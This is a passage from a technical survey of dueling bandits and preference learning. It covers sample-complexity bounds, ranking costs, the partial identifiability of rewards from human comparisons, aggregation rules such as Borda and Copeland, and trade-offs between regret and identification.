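Saad and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated preferences with 64 options, where each loser had clear results against about 30 per cent of the other losers and tied with the rest. It used fewer comparisons than an earlier algorithm built for direct confirmation, at every strength of preference between losers that they tried. Another earlier method, which finds strong rivals and then verifies them, was sometimes competitive at 64 options, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster as the number of options increased from 100 to 900.

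### Lower bounds on search and certification

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid one of the two costs? Saad and colleagues' lower bounds suggest not, at least for matrices with no gap above 0.25. Any algorithm that meets the fixed-confidence condition needs, on average, at least

¼ × log(1/(4δ)) × Σᵢ 1/gᵢ²

comparisons, where gᵢ is the gap of loser i's heaviest defeat. That covers certification. The bound for search takes a matrix without ties and rearranges it, so that each loser suffers the same defeats but at the hands of different rivals. For any given algorithm, some rearrangement forces a long search with probability at least δ. An algorithm may be lucky on one particular matrix, but it can't be lucky on all of them.

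The bounds concern the number of comparisons that suffices with probability 1 − δ, which can be much larger than the average. Karnin's *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (2016) showed that when δ is very small, identifying the best option takes essentially no more comparisons than verifying it. In his method for dueling bandits, only verification contributes to the part of the expected number of comparisons that grows with log(1/δ). Saad and colleagues show that the high-probability number can be up to K times as large as the expected number, because it must allow for an unlucky search. Someone who has to fix an annotation budget in advance would want the high-probability number.

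If the winner is also the option that beats each loser by the largest margin, the earlier method of confirming the winner directly already uses the fewest comparisons possible, up to logarithmic factors. This condition always holds under the Bradley–Terry model, because the option with the highest reward has the largest advantage over every other option. Comparing losers with each other therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed only when people's preferences depart from that model.

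### Minimising regret in the same cycle

In the cycle, a learner that minimises regret also has reason to compare losers with each other. To rule out a loser, the learner can compare it with option 1, which adds 0.05 to the regret and yields evidence of d(0.4, ½) = 0.0201 per comparison. Comparing it with its strong rival instead adds 0.1 to the regret but yields d(0.1, ½) = 0.368, which is about 18 times as much evidence for twice the regret.

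The lower bound in the previous section gives a regret of 7.45 log T over T rounds for ruling out all three losers by comparing them with option 1, and 0.815 log T, roughly a ninth as much, for comparing them with their strong rivals. Over a million rounds, the regret is 103 with the first method and 11 with the second. Komiyama and colleagues therefore recommend comparing option 2 with 4, 3 with 2, and 4 with 3. In their simulation of this matrix, RMED2 did much better than RMED1, which relies mainly on comparisons with the winner.

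So the two goals don't always disagree about which comparisons to make. Here both favour the three lopsided pairs.

### The price of a full ranking

To rank options, a learner has to separate every option from its neighbours. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, assume that a true order exists and that the higher of any two options wins more than half the time. Their algorithm needs at most about

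Σᵢ (1/Δᵢ²) × (log log(1/Δᵢ) + log(n/δ))

comparisons for n options. In this formula, Δᵢ is the gap between option i and whichever other option is hardest to tell apart from it.

The algorithm inserts options one at a time into an ordered list by binary search. Since any answer may be misleading, it keeps checking the new option against both ends of the current interval and backs up if a result doesn't fit. The gaps are unknown, so it starts by assuming a large one. If it can't place the option with confidence, it reports the placement as uncertain and tries again with a smaller assumed gap.

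Ren and colleagues prove that this number of comparisons is optimal up to a constant factor under mild conditions, provided preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if i ranks above j and j above k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. They also show that asking people to pick a favourite from a longer list doesn't, in general, reduce the number of queries needed when choices follow the list version of the Bradley–Terry model.

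How much more a ranking costs than the winner depends on where the close pairs are. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and each option beats the next one down with probability 0.6, roughly the spacing in one of Ren and colleagues' simulations. The sums of inverse squared gaps are then:

| Options | Naming the best | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 176 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 537 | 10,000 |

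The logarithm that multiplies the sum is also larger for a ranking, log(n/δ) instead of log(1/δ). An option far down the list loses to the winner almost every time, so it is easy to rule out and adds about 4 to the first sum. But it is as hard to separate from its neighbours as any other option, so it adds 100 to the second. If every pair had a gap of 0.1 instead, the two sums for 100 options would be 9,900 and 10,000, and apart from the logarithm, finding the ranking would take few more comparisons than finding the winner.

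Several results describe the worst case when the learner may ignore gaps below a fixed tolerance. Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, show that under strong transitivity alone, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to n for finding the best option and n² for a ranking. Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning*, add the condition that the gap between i and k is never larger than the gaps from i to j and from j to k combined, which reduces the comparisons needed for a ranking to the order of n log n. If the only assumption is that the options have a consistent order, even finding the best one takes on the order of n² comparisons. Saad and colleagues' search also takes on the order of n² comparisons if each loser has only one strong rival.

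Without strong transitivity, options far apart in the ranking can be harder to compare than neighbours. *Active Ranking without Strong Stochastic Transitivity* (Lou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which option 1 beats 2 and option 2 beats 3, each with probability 0.8, but option 1 beats 3 with probability only 0.501. Settling the last pair directly would take on the order of a million comparisons, but this is unnecessary because the other two results imply that 1 ranks above 3.

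Their algorithm, Probe-Rank, uses such inferences. It compares pairs with gradually increasing precision, records each clear result, and infers whatever follows from the results so far. The number of comparisons it needs depends only on the gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but with an additional factor of n, because the neighbours are not known in advance. In simulations with up to 100 options, it needed far fewer comparisons than Ren and colleagues' algorithm when distant pairs were the hard ones. When strong transitivity held, it did worse as the number of options grew. Lou and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor is unavoidable in the worst case.

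### From a ranking to the matrix and the reward

A learner can rank Lou and colleagues' three options correctly without knowing whether option 1 beats option 3 with probability 0.501 or 0.99. To know the matrix, it has to estimate that entry too, and with many options the main difficulty is the number of entries. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all 4,950 entries for 100 options to within 0.05, with a total error probability of 5 per cent, takes about 12 million comparisons.

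Assumptions about the matrix can reduce this, but a consistent order by itself doesn't help much. It determines whether each entry is above or below one half, but not by how much. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that under weak or moderate transitivity, no method can estimate the probabilities consistently in the worst case, whereas strong transitivity constrains the entries enough to make consistent estimation possible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 99 differences in reward determine all 4,950 entries.

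Learning those differences requires different comparisons from finding the winner, because lopsided pairs are the best for eliminating options but among the worst for measuring rewards. If one option beats another 90 per cent of the time, 10 comparisons are enough to tell which is ahead with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating the difference in their rewards with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,100, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at that point and a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the reward. An evenly matched pair needs only 400 comparisons for the same precision.

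All this assumes that a reward function fits the preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that real data may violate the Bradley–Terry model, and that it has been unclear what the fitted scores then represent. In the cycle example, suppose a developer fits Bradley–Terry rewards to unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. Options 2, 3 and 4 win equally often overall, so they get the same reward, and option 1 gets a reward 0.41 higher. The fitted model correctly ranks option 1 first and gives its chance of beating each rival as exactly 0.6. For each pair among options 2, 3 and 4, the model predicts 0.5, but the true probability is 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this prediction.

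## What comparisons cannot reveal about an objective

The Bradley–Terry fit to the four-option cycle was wrong because the model could not represent those preferences. But even when the model is exactly right, two different rewards can lead to the same answers to every question, in which case no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

### Ambiguity and ambiguity tolerance

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe this problem with two functions. The function f takes a reward and gives the data that people with that reward would produce if the learner could ask without limit. The function g takes a reward and gives whatever the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity of a kind of data is the set of rewards that all give the same f. The ambiguity tolerance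 of a use is the set of rewards that all give the same g. The data are sufficient for the use if, for any two rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Comparisons can't determine the additive constant in a Bradley–Terry reward, but this ambiguity is harmless. If the rewards of all three styles of summary are 5 too high, A is still the best option. KL-regularised optimisation also gives the same policy, because the extra factor exp(5β) appears in every weight and cancels.

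In tasks with many steps, comparisons also cannot reveal a less obvious kind of change to the reward, called potential shaping. Suppose someone adds 3 to a robot's reward whenever it enters the kitchen and subtracts 3 whenever it leaves. If the robot starts and ends each day outside the kitchen, the additions and subtractions cancel, so they change neither people's comparisons of whole days nor the best way to spend a day.

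Skalse and colleagues find that most common kinds of data leave only harmless ambiguity if the developer wants an optimal policy for the environment that the data came from. Comparisons without noise are an exception. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with two actions. The safe action always brings a reward of 0. The risky action brings a loss of 10 half the time and a win the other half, and the best action depends on what the win is worth:

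| Value of a win | Order of the outcomes | Average reward of the risky action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | win, safe, loss | +0.5 | risky |
| 9 | win, safe, loss | −0.5 | safe |

If people always choose the one of two outcomes with the higher reward, their answers are the same in both rows. The comparisons establish the order of the outcomes, but the decision depends on whether the win is further above the safe outcome than the loss is below it.

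### Three ways that summed reward fails

Most work on learning from comparisons between stretches of behaviour assumes that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward, apart from some noise. Knox and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind may not lead to a reward with the right optimal policies, and they give three situations in which this happens.

Comparisons can fail to reveal an objective even when they contain no noise and the task involves no chance. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one bad step with a penalty of 1, or in two mild steps with a penalty of 0.4 each. The two mild steps are better, since their penalties total 0.8. If the penalty for each mild step is 0.6 instead, the single bad step is better. But someone who compares one step at a time, without error, prefers a mild step to the bad one in both cases.

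The next failure occurs when episodes can vary in length, and it persists even with noisy answers. An agent that receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal should get there quickly. If the learned reward is 2 higher at every step, the agent receives +1 per step and should avoid the goal for as long as possible. Comparisons between stretches of equal length can't reveal this error, because both totals rise by the same amount. Knox and colleagues found that the error made learning fail badly in grid-world experiments unless they corrected for it. Skalse and colleagues reach a more favourable result for noisy comparisons because they allow stretches of different lengths, including an empty one, and comparing a single step with an empty stretch shows whether the step's reward is positive.

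The third failure concerns the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose an agent can have 5 now or 8 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward is worth 4 and the agent should take the 5. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth 7.2 and the agent should wait. Comparisons of single steps show how people rank 5 and 8 but not how much they discount a delay. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language-model applications use stretches of length one. This does no harm if each response is a complete task, but the comparisons don't supply the discount factor a developer would need to optimise a whole conversation.

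### Strength of preference from noise

Noisy answers can contain more information than perfect ones. In the Bradley–Terry model, how often a person chooses the option with lower reward shows how large the difference in reward is. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with this kind of noise leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward function than comparisons without it.

How useful the noise is depends on how much there is. With the gamble's current rewards, people would choose the safe outcome over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Few annotation budgets would cover enough comparisons to detect this difference. If people were ten times as noisy, which has the same effect as dividing all the rewards by ten, they would choose the win 75 per cent of the time if it is worth 11 and 71 per cent if it is worth 9. About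 1,400 comparisons would then be enough to distinguish the two cases with a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

This requires the learner to know the form of the noise. With the rewards still divided by ten, suppose a win is worth 1.1 and a loss −1. Suppose also that people think harder about losses and answer those questions with half the usual noise. They then choose the safe outcome over the loss 88 per cent of the time, whereas the standard model predicts 73 per cent. A learner that assumes equal noise concludes that the loss is worth −2 and the gamble has an average reward of −0.45, so it turns the gamble down even though the true average is +0.05.

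Whitfill and Slocum give a more familiar case. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The two choice frequencies are almost equal, so a Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any given pair of responses, so the model can't estimate how often people prefer one response to the other unless it pools data from similar pairs.

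Economists have met the same problem. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state in *Time Will Tell* that preferences cannot be inferred from noisy choices without assumptions about how the noise is distributed. Even which of two options a person prefers can be in doubt. If an option seems better by 1 on 60 per cent of occasions and worse by 3 on the rest, a person chooses it most of the time even though it is worse by 0.6 on average. They propose recording response times as well, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. If the distribution of response times meets a certain condition, preferences can be inferred without any assumption about the form of the noise.

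Extra questions about single responses can also help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response both an average reward and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine both, since doubling every average and every spread leaves the answers unchanged. Doubling them would not alter which gambles are worth taking, but it would affect KL-regularised optimisation in the same way as doubling β. The paper proposes asking how often each response clears two fixed standards. If a response clears a standard of 0 in 84 per cent of answers and a standard of 1 in 50 per cent, its average is 1 and its spread is 1. If it instead clears the lower standard in 69 per cent, its spread is 2.

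Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers directly how strong their preferences were. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, which took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. The amounts did not follow the logistic distribution that Bradley–Terry implies. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This is good evidence that the amounts are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are right, because the test used the same kind of answer as the training and nobody actually paid.

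### Strength of preference from risk

Another way to find out whether the gamble is worth taking is to ask a person to choose between the safe action and the risky one before seeing how the risky one turns out. This takes only one question. Repeating the question with different odds also helps show how much a win is worth. The person should switch to the gamble once the chance of winning passes 10/21 (48 per cent) if a win is worth 11, or 10/19 (53 per cent) if it is worth 9.

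Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out how much a learner can infer from watching decisions of this kind. Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treatment is better when q is above c, so the probability at which the doctor starts to treat reveals how the doctor weighs the two errors.

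To locate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' chances of a heart attack are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 74 decisions determine c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability. If every case is clear-cut, p is zero and no number of decisions is enough. Any competent doctor treats the patients who are certainly ill and sends home the ones who are certainly well, whatever value that doctor puts on the two mistakes.

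This method replaces an assumption about noise with one about how people handle risk. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the decision-maker minimises expected cost and that the learner knows the true probabilities. They can relax the first assumption somewhat, for example to allow for a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. But suppose a doctor starts to treat when the records imply a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack, which the doctor misjudges as 20 per cent. The learner infers that the doctor thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor thinks it is four times as bad.

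Knox and colleagues propose a related change to the comparisons themselves. In their model, people judge a stretch of behaviour by how far its actions fell short of the best available ones, rather than by its total reward. If the gamble is worth taking, they prefer it to the safe action even when it ends in a loss. Unlimited answers of this kind, with or without noise, always lead to a reward with the right optimal policies. The model also predicted the choices of people recruited online better than summed reward did. However, the delivery task they judged had no chance events, so the experiment doesn't show that they would ignore luck. The model also requires people to recognise the best action.

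### When there is no single objective

So far there has been one true reward, even if the learner could not find it, but a group of people may not have one. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to put X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if no pair is tied, a reward can match every majority only when the majorities contain no cycle.

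When people disagree, comparisons can fail to show which option has the higher average value, even if the preferences form no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users value the information at −1 and the other 20 per cent, the low-income students, value it at 20, the average value is +3.2, but the chatbot's developers see only that 80 per cent of answers go against it. They would see the same answers if the low-income students valued it at 2, which would make the average −0.4.

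Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. For any method that turns unlimited anonymous comparisons into a single score for each option, there is some population for which the scores rank the options differently than average utility does. The ranking is correct if the variation between people has the same distribution for every option and that distribution is not too unusual, but the Pell Grant divides students much more than most topics do.

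Mixing two labelling tasks has a similar effect. In one public dataset, some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward on each part and another on both, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The reward trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of the prompts, the reward trained on harmlessness for 4 per cent, and the combined reward for 25 per cent. When they estimated a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the bottom of the range, the rate fell to 13 per cent. This method's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the standard combined reward.

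### Borda and Copeland winners

If there is no common reward, a developer can still define the best option directly from the preference matrix. The Condorcet winner is one such definition, but it may not exist. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, found none in a Microsoft dataset of web-search rankings. Two alternatives always exist, although there may be ties:

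- The Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is its average probability of beating each of the other options.
- The Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options.

If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the Copeland winner, but it need not be the Borda winner. A small version of an example from Jamieson and colleagues shows the difference:

| | against X | against Y | against Z | Borda score | Options beaten |
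|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 |
| **Y** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.745 | 1 |
| **Z** | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.245 | 0 |

X is barely ahead of both rivals, so it is the Condorcet and Copeland winner. Y loses narrowly to X but beats Z every time, which makes it the Borda winner. Jamieson and colleagues think the Borda winner is clearly the better choice in a case like this. The Borda result is also more robust. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 15,000 comparisons to establish that X is ahead of Y, and a small survey could easily put Y ahead instead.

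On the other hand, Y leads only because Z is on the list. Without Z, X has the higher Borda score, even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. This matters for language models because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks options by Borda score when the data cover all pairs equally. A developer who fits one has therefore chosen the Borda rule, perhaps without knowing it, and the result can depend on which poor responses happened to be in the dataset.

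The choice of rule also affects which comparisons a learner needs. In the four-option cycle, 39 comparisons among the losers were enough to identify option 1, assuming a Condorcet winner existed. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, point out that these comparisons aren't enough for a learner looking for the Copeland winner. If option 1 lost to the other three, each of them would beat two options and option 1 would beat none, so the learner has to compare option 1 with them directly.

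Estimating Borda scores requires comparisons with every kind of rival, including bad ones, and those comparisons add regret. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* that worst-case regret relative to the Borda winner grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, so a run a thousand times as long has a hundred times the regret.

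### Is identification an ill-posed aim?

These results suggest an objection to identification as a goal. There may be no "true objective" for a learner to find if even unlimited answers are compatible with many rewards, if choosing among those rewards takes assumptions about noise or risk, and if a divided group has no common reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept much of this for the related problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. They expect some ambiguity and some error in models of human behaviour to remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on human comparisons can produce useful policies, but that the learned reward is only partly identified and depends on how the method aggregates people's answers.

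The usual response is to aim for less than the exact reward. Knox and colleagues, for example, count a reward as identified if it has the same optimal policies as the true one. The target is then an equivalence class, a set of rewards whose differences don't matter for the purpose, and a learner can choose its questions to narrow the possibilities to one class. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) similarly works out which rewards produce the same comparisons, then examines what it can guarantee despite the ambiguity. When a group disagrees, the developer can choose a rule for picking the winner. The Borda winner of a given list of options depends only on the preference matrix, so enough comparisons will identify it unless there is a tie.

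Under this reply, identification is well defined only relative to a purpose and a rule. Skalse and Abate note that a system which only has to imitate someone doesn't need that person's true preferences, whereas a system meant to understand the person's intentions does. An equivalence class narrow enough for one task may be too broad when a developer reuses the reward in another. No number of comparisons can show whether a 51 per cent majority for X should count for more than a unanimous preference for Y over Z.

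Part of the same objection applies to regret minimisation, because regret is the loss relative to the best option, and someone has to define "best". A learner that shows only X has no regret if the best option is the Condorcet winner, but has a regret of 0.235 in every round if it is the Borda winner.

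## Whether one procedure can serve both goals

A developer might hope that a learner with little regret along the way also ends up with a good final choice. Up to a point this is guaranteed. Suppose a learner has made T choices and must now recommend one option for good. It can pick one of its past choices at random and recommend that. The expected loss of the recommendation is then the average loss of the past choices:

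expected simple regret = expected cumulative regret / T

If cumulative regret grows with log T, simple regret falls at least as fast as (log T)/T. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, begin with this bound and then show that a learner can achieve far lower simple regret if it ignores cumulative regret. They study ordinary bandits, with rewards between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream and cares only about the one it then sells.

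### Why low regret limits the final answer

Suppose a learner guarantees that its cumulative regret is at most a constant times ε(T) on every problem in which rewards are 0 or 1. Take any three or more options with different success rates, none of them equal to 1. Bubeck and colleagues prove that these options can be arranged in some order for which

expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × exp(−D × ε(T))

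where Δ is the gap between the best option and the second best, and D is a constant that doesn't depend on T. The bound holds however the learner turns its data into a recommendation. The theorem has to allow for reordering because a learner that always recommends option 1 is sometimes right by luck.

The proof relies on unlucky runs. Suppose three options succeed 60, 50 and 40 per cent of the time, and the best and worst both fail on every trial. The learner then cannot tell which of these two has the 60 per cent rate and which has the 40. If it recommends the middle option, it gives up 0.1 in success probability. If it recommends either of the other two, it is wrong under one of the two possible assignments of those rates. Averaged over both assignments, it misses the best option at least half the time in such runs.

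Such runs are rarer when these two options get more trials. With 10 trials each, both fail every time in about one run in 1.6 million. With 5 trials each, this happens in one run in 1,300. A low-regret learner soon stops trying an option that has only failed, so it is more likely to be misled in this way.

If ε(T) is log T, the right-hand side becomes (Δ/2) × T^(−D), which is polynomial decay. The standard example is the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, UCB. It adds a bonus of √(α log t / number of trials) to each option's average, where t is the current round, and plays the option with the highest total. If it finally recommends the option it has played most, its simple regret for large T is at most

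(N/(α − 1)) × (T/N − 1)^(−2(α − 1))

for N options. With α = 2, doubling T divides this bound by about four. A larger α makes the learner explore more, which raises the bound on cumulative regret and makes the final error fall faster.

Even sampling tries every option equally often and recommends the one with the best average. Its simple regret is at most the sum of Δᵢ × exp(−Δᵢ² × T/N) over the losing options, where Δᵢ is the gap between option i and the best. In the three-option example, going from 3,000 trials to 6,000 divides this bound by about 22,000. But its cumulative regret grows in proportion to T.

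Bubeck and colleagues describe an intermediate schedule that explores once, plays its current recommendation once, explores again, plays the new recommendation twice, and so on with ever longer stretches. In a million rounds it explores 1,413 times. If the exploratory trials sample the options evenly, cumulative regret grows as √T and the bound on the final error falls exponentially in √T. As the theorem predicts, a learner that accepts more regret can have a smaller final error.

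### When the low-regret learner explores better

These statements apply to large T, which a real budget may never reach. With 20 options and 2,000 trials, sampling evenly gives each option only 100 trials. For an option 0.1 behind the best, the factor exp(−Δᵢ² × T/N) is still 0.37. UCB would by then have used most of its trials on the few options near the top, where they are more useful.

Bubeck and colleagues ran two simulations with 20 options, each averaged over 10,000 runs. In one of them, sampling the options evenly was competitive with UCB for about the first 80 rounds, after which UCB had the lower simple regret. The theorem guarantees that sampling evenly eventually overtakes UCB, but they never saw this happen, because simple regret is usually below computer precision when the number of rounds is large. For very small numbers of rounds, they say little can be concluded either way.

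So the theorem is a poor reason to avoid a regret-minimising learner when there are many options and few trials. It matters more to someone who needs an extremely small chance of error and can run a long test.

### What the second slot changes

Bubeck and colleagues prove their theorem for numerical rewards, but a short argument gives a similar limit for strong regret. Every comparison of two different options adds at least Δ/2 to gap-weighted strong regret, where Δ here is the winner's smallest gap. A learner with regret R has therefore made at most 2R/Δ of these comparisons, which are the only informative ones. If no preference is completely certain, swapping the winner with a loser lowers the probability of any sequence of m answers by at most a factor exponential in m. The chance of a wrong final answer therefore can't shrink faster than exponentially in R, and if R grows with log T,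 it again shrinks only polynomially in T.

Weak regret has no such limit, because testing challengers against the winner adds no regret. In the earlier example where option 1 beats options 2 and 3 with probability 0.7, a learner that minimises strong regret makes about 336 informative comparisons in a million rounds, while one that minimises weak regret can make a million. The extra comparisons may add little, since 336 already bring the chance of a wrong answer down to roughly one in a million.

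Whether recommending a random past choice works also depends on the kind of regret. If the learner picks a random round and then one of that round's two options at random, the expected loss of its recommendation is the gap-weighted strong regret divided by T. This does not hold for weak regret. If A is the winner, a learner that compares A with B in every round has no weak regret, but it chooses both options equally often, so it would have to use the comparison results to identify A.

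### One tournament with different continuations

Wang and Ding use the second slot to build what they describe as the first unified framework for identification, weak regret and strong regret. All versions begin with the same search for the winner but differ in how they use the winner afterwards. In ordinary bandits, exploring first and committing to the result is suboptimal for cumulative regret, but with two slots the learner can commit in one and keep testing in the other.

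The search starts from an arbitrary option, the first champion, and divides the rest into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The options in each block play a knockout tournament, and the winner then meets the champion. With 256 options, there are eight blocks, and the last has 128 options. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is either the first champion or a member of exactly one block. If it starts in a block, it has to win that block, beat the champion and then win its remaining matches. Matches between the other options can go either way, so those options may form cycles.

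The procedure divides half of the permitted error probability among the block tournaments in proportion to their size, and the other half equally among the matches with the champion. Larger blocks have more matches, so they get looser error limits. This keeps the total number of comparisons proportional to the number of options, whereas an equal division among blocks would add a slowly growing factor.

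The bounds below leave out constants. N is the number of options, Δ is the smallest gap between any two of them, and regret is binary.

| Goal | What follows the search | Expected comparisons or regret |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with error δ | Stop and name the champion | (N/Δ²) × (log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ)) |
| Weak regret | Keep testing the champion against every challenger | (N/Δ²) × log(1/Δ) |
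| Strong regret, T known | Compare the champion with itself until round T | (N/Δ²) × (log T + log(1/Δ)) |
| Strong regret, T unknown | Alternate stricter searches with longer stretches of self-comparison | (N/Δ²) × (log T + log(1/Δ) × log log T) |

For weak regret, the search may err with probability up to 1/4, since later tests can correct a mistake. The learner then compares the champion with every other option. Any option that seems to beat the champion enters a tournament with it, and the winner becomes the next champion. The permitted error probability starts at 1/64 and falls by a factor of four in each pass.

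The learner can also report its champion at confidence 1 − δ and keep testing. Both the time until the report and the total weak regret then stay within the bound for identification, so one procedure serves both identification and low weak regret. To limit strong regret, the learner has to proceed differently after the report, because continued testing adds to strong regret in every round. Wang and Ding don't claim that a single policy is best for all the goals.

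### How well the shared search performs

In simulations with 256 options, the search identified the winner after about 12,700 comparisons, while an ordinary knockout tournament took about 10,700. Both identified the correct winner in all 100 runs. A search that could serve every goal therefore used about 20 per cent more comparisons than one built only for identification.

The results for regret were mixed. Over 50,000 rounds, the new method had a mean weak regret of about 10,000, compared with 20,600 for Winner Stays. Over 100,000 rounds, its strong regret was 22,000 when T was given in advance, slightly better than the 25,900 of Saha and Gaillard's method, but 62,800 when T was not given. The version that runs without T discards its data before each new search. When Wang and Ding kept the old results over a million rounds, it needed only a third as many new comparisons, but they have no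 guarantee for that variant.

A direct test of both goals together is more revealing. Wang and Ding compared their method with one that Ma and colleagues published in 2025, again with 256 options. The first set of preferences had cycles among the losers, and the second had a consistent order:

| Preferences | Method | Comparisons until it names the winner | Weak regret over 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
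| Cyclic | Wang and Ding | 12,700 | 12,000 |
| Cyclic | Ma and colleagues | 28,000 | 4,000 |
| Ordered | Wang and Ding | 21,200 | 20,500 |
| Ordered | Ma and colleagues | 27,300 | 560 |

The older method takes longer to identify the winner but has far less weak regret, because it keeps its current favourite in every comparison, and most comparisons add no weak regret once that favourite is the winner. The tournaments find the winner sooner by comparing losers with one another, but each of those comparisons adds weak regret. Even with two slots, a developer still has to choose between a faster answer and less regret, although both methods do reasonably well on speed and regret.

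Committing to an answer also carries a risk that average regret does not show. In a stress test with 32 options and a loose error limit, the learner searched once and then compared its champion with itself for the rest of a million rounds. It chose wrongly in 27 of 5,000 runs. Strong regret in those runs was a million, about 40 times the average in the other runs.

### The damage from nearly tied losers

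Because Δ also covers the gaps between losers, a near-tie among them makes all these bounds very large. Wang and Ding prove that a tighter analysis could not remove this effect for their weak-regret method.

The proof uses four options. The opening search has a fixed chance of returning a loser. The next pass compares this loser with every other option, including one almost equal to it, and continues until one of that pair is clearly ahead. If the gap between the two is γ, this takes on the order of (1/γ²) × log(1/γ) comparisons, and each adds a unit of weak regret. Expected regret therefore grows without limit as γ approaches zero, even though the winner's lead stays the same.

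In simulations the comparison with a specialised algorithm depended on which gap was small. The specialist was the method from Saad and colleagues' 2024 paper whose regret depends on the winner's lead. These are the mean weak regrets over a million rounds with 256 options:

| Winner's gap | Gap between losers | Wang and Ding | Wang and Ding with a known winner's gap | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
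| 0.30 | 0.10 | 229,000 | 7,700 | 15,100 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 48,100 | 32,200 | 468,000 |

If the learner knows the winner's gap, it can cap the length of its matches, and it then beats the specialist in both rows. Otherwise, it can spend most of its effort working out preferences between losers, which neither goal requires.

### The price of identifying with little regret

Yang, Tan and Jin (2026) study the trade-off directly for numerical rewards in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*. Their learner performs fixed-confidence identification, but it tries to minimise regret, rather than the number of trials, before it stops. They motivate this with clinical trials, where researchers need a reliable answer and inferior treatments leave patients worse off.

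They prove that for small δ, the regret before stopping is at least

log(1/δ) × Σᵢ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ₁)

where μ₁ is the average reward of the best option, the sum runs over the others, and kl(μᵢ, μ₁) is the KL divergence between rewards with averages μᵢ and μ₁. The same sum multiplied by log T is the minimum for a learner that only wants low regret over T rounds. Measured in regret, the two tasks are equally hard, with 1/δ in place of T.

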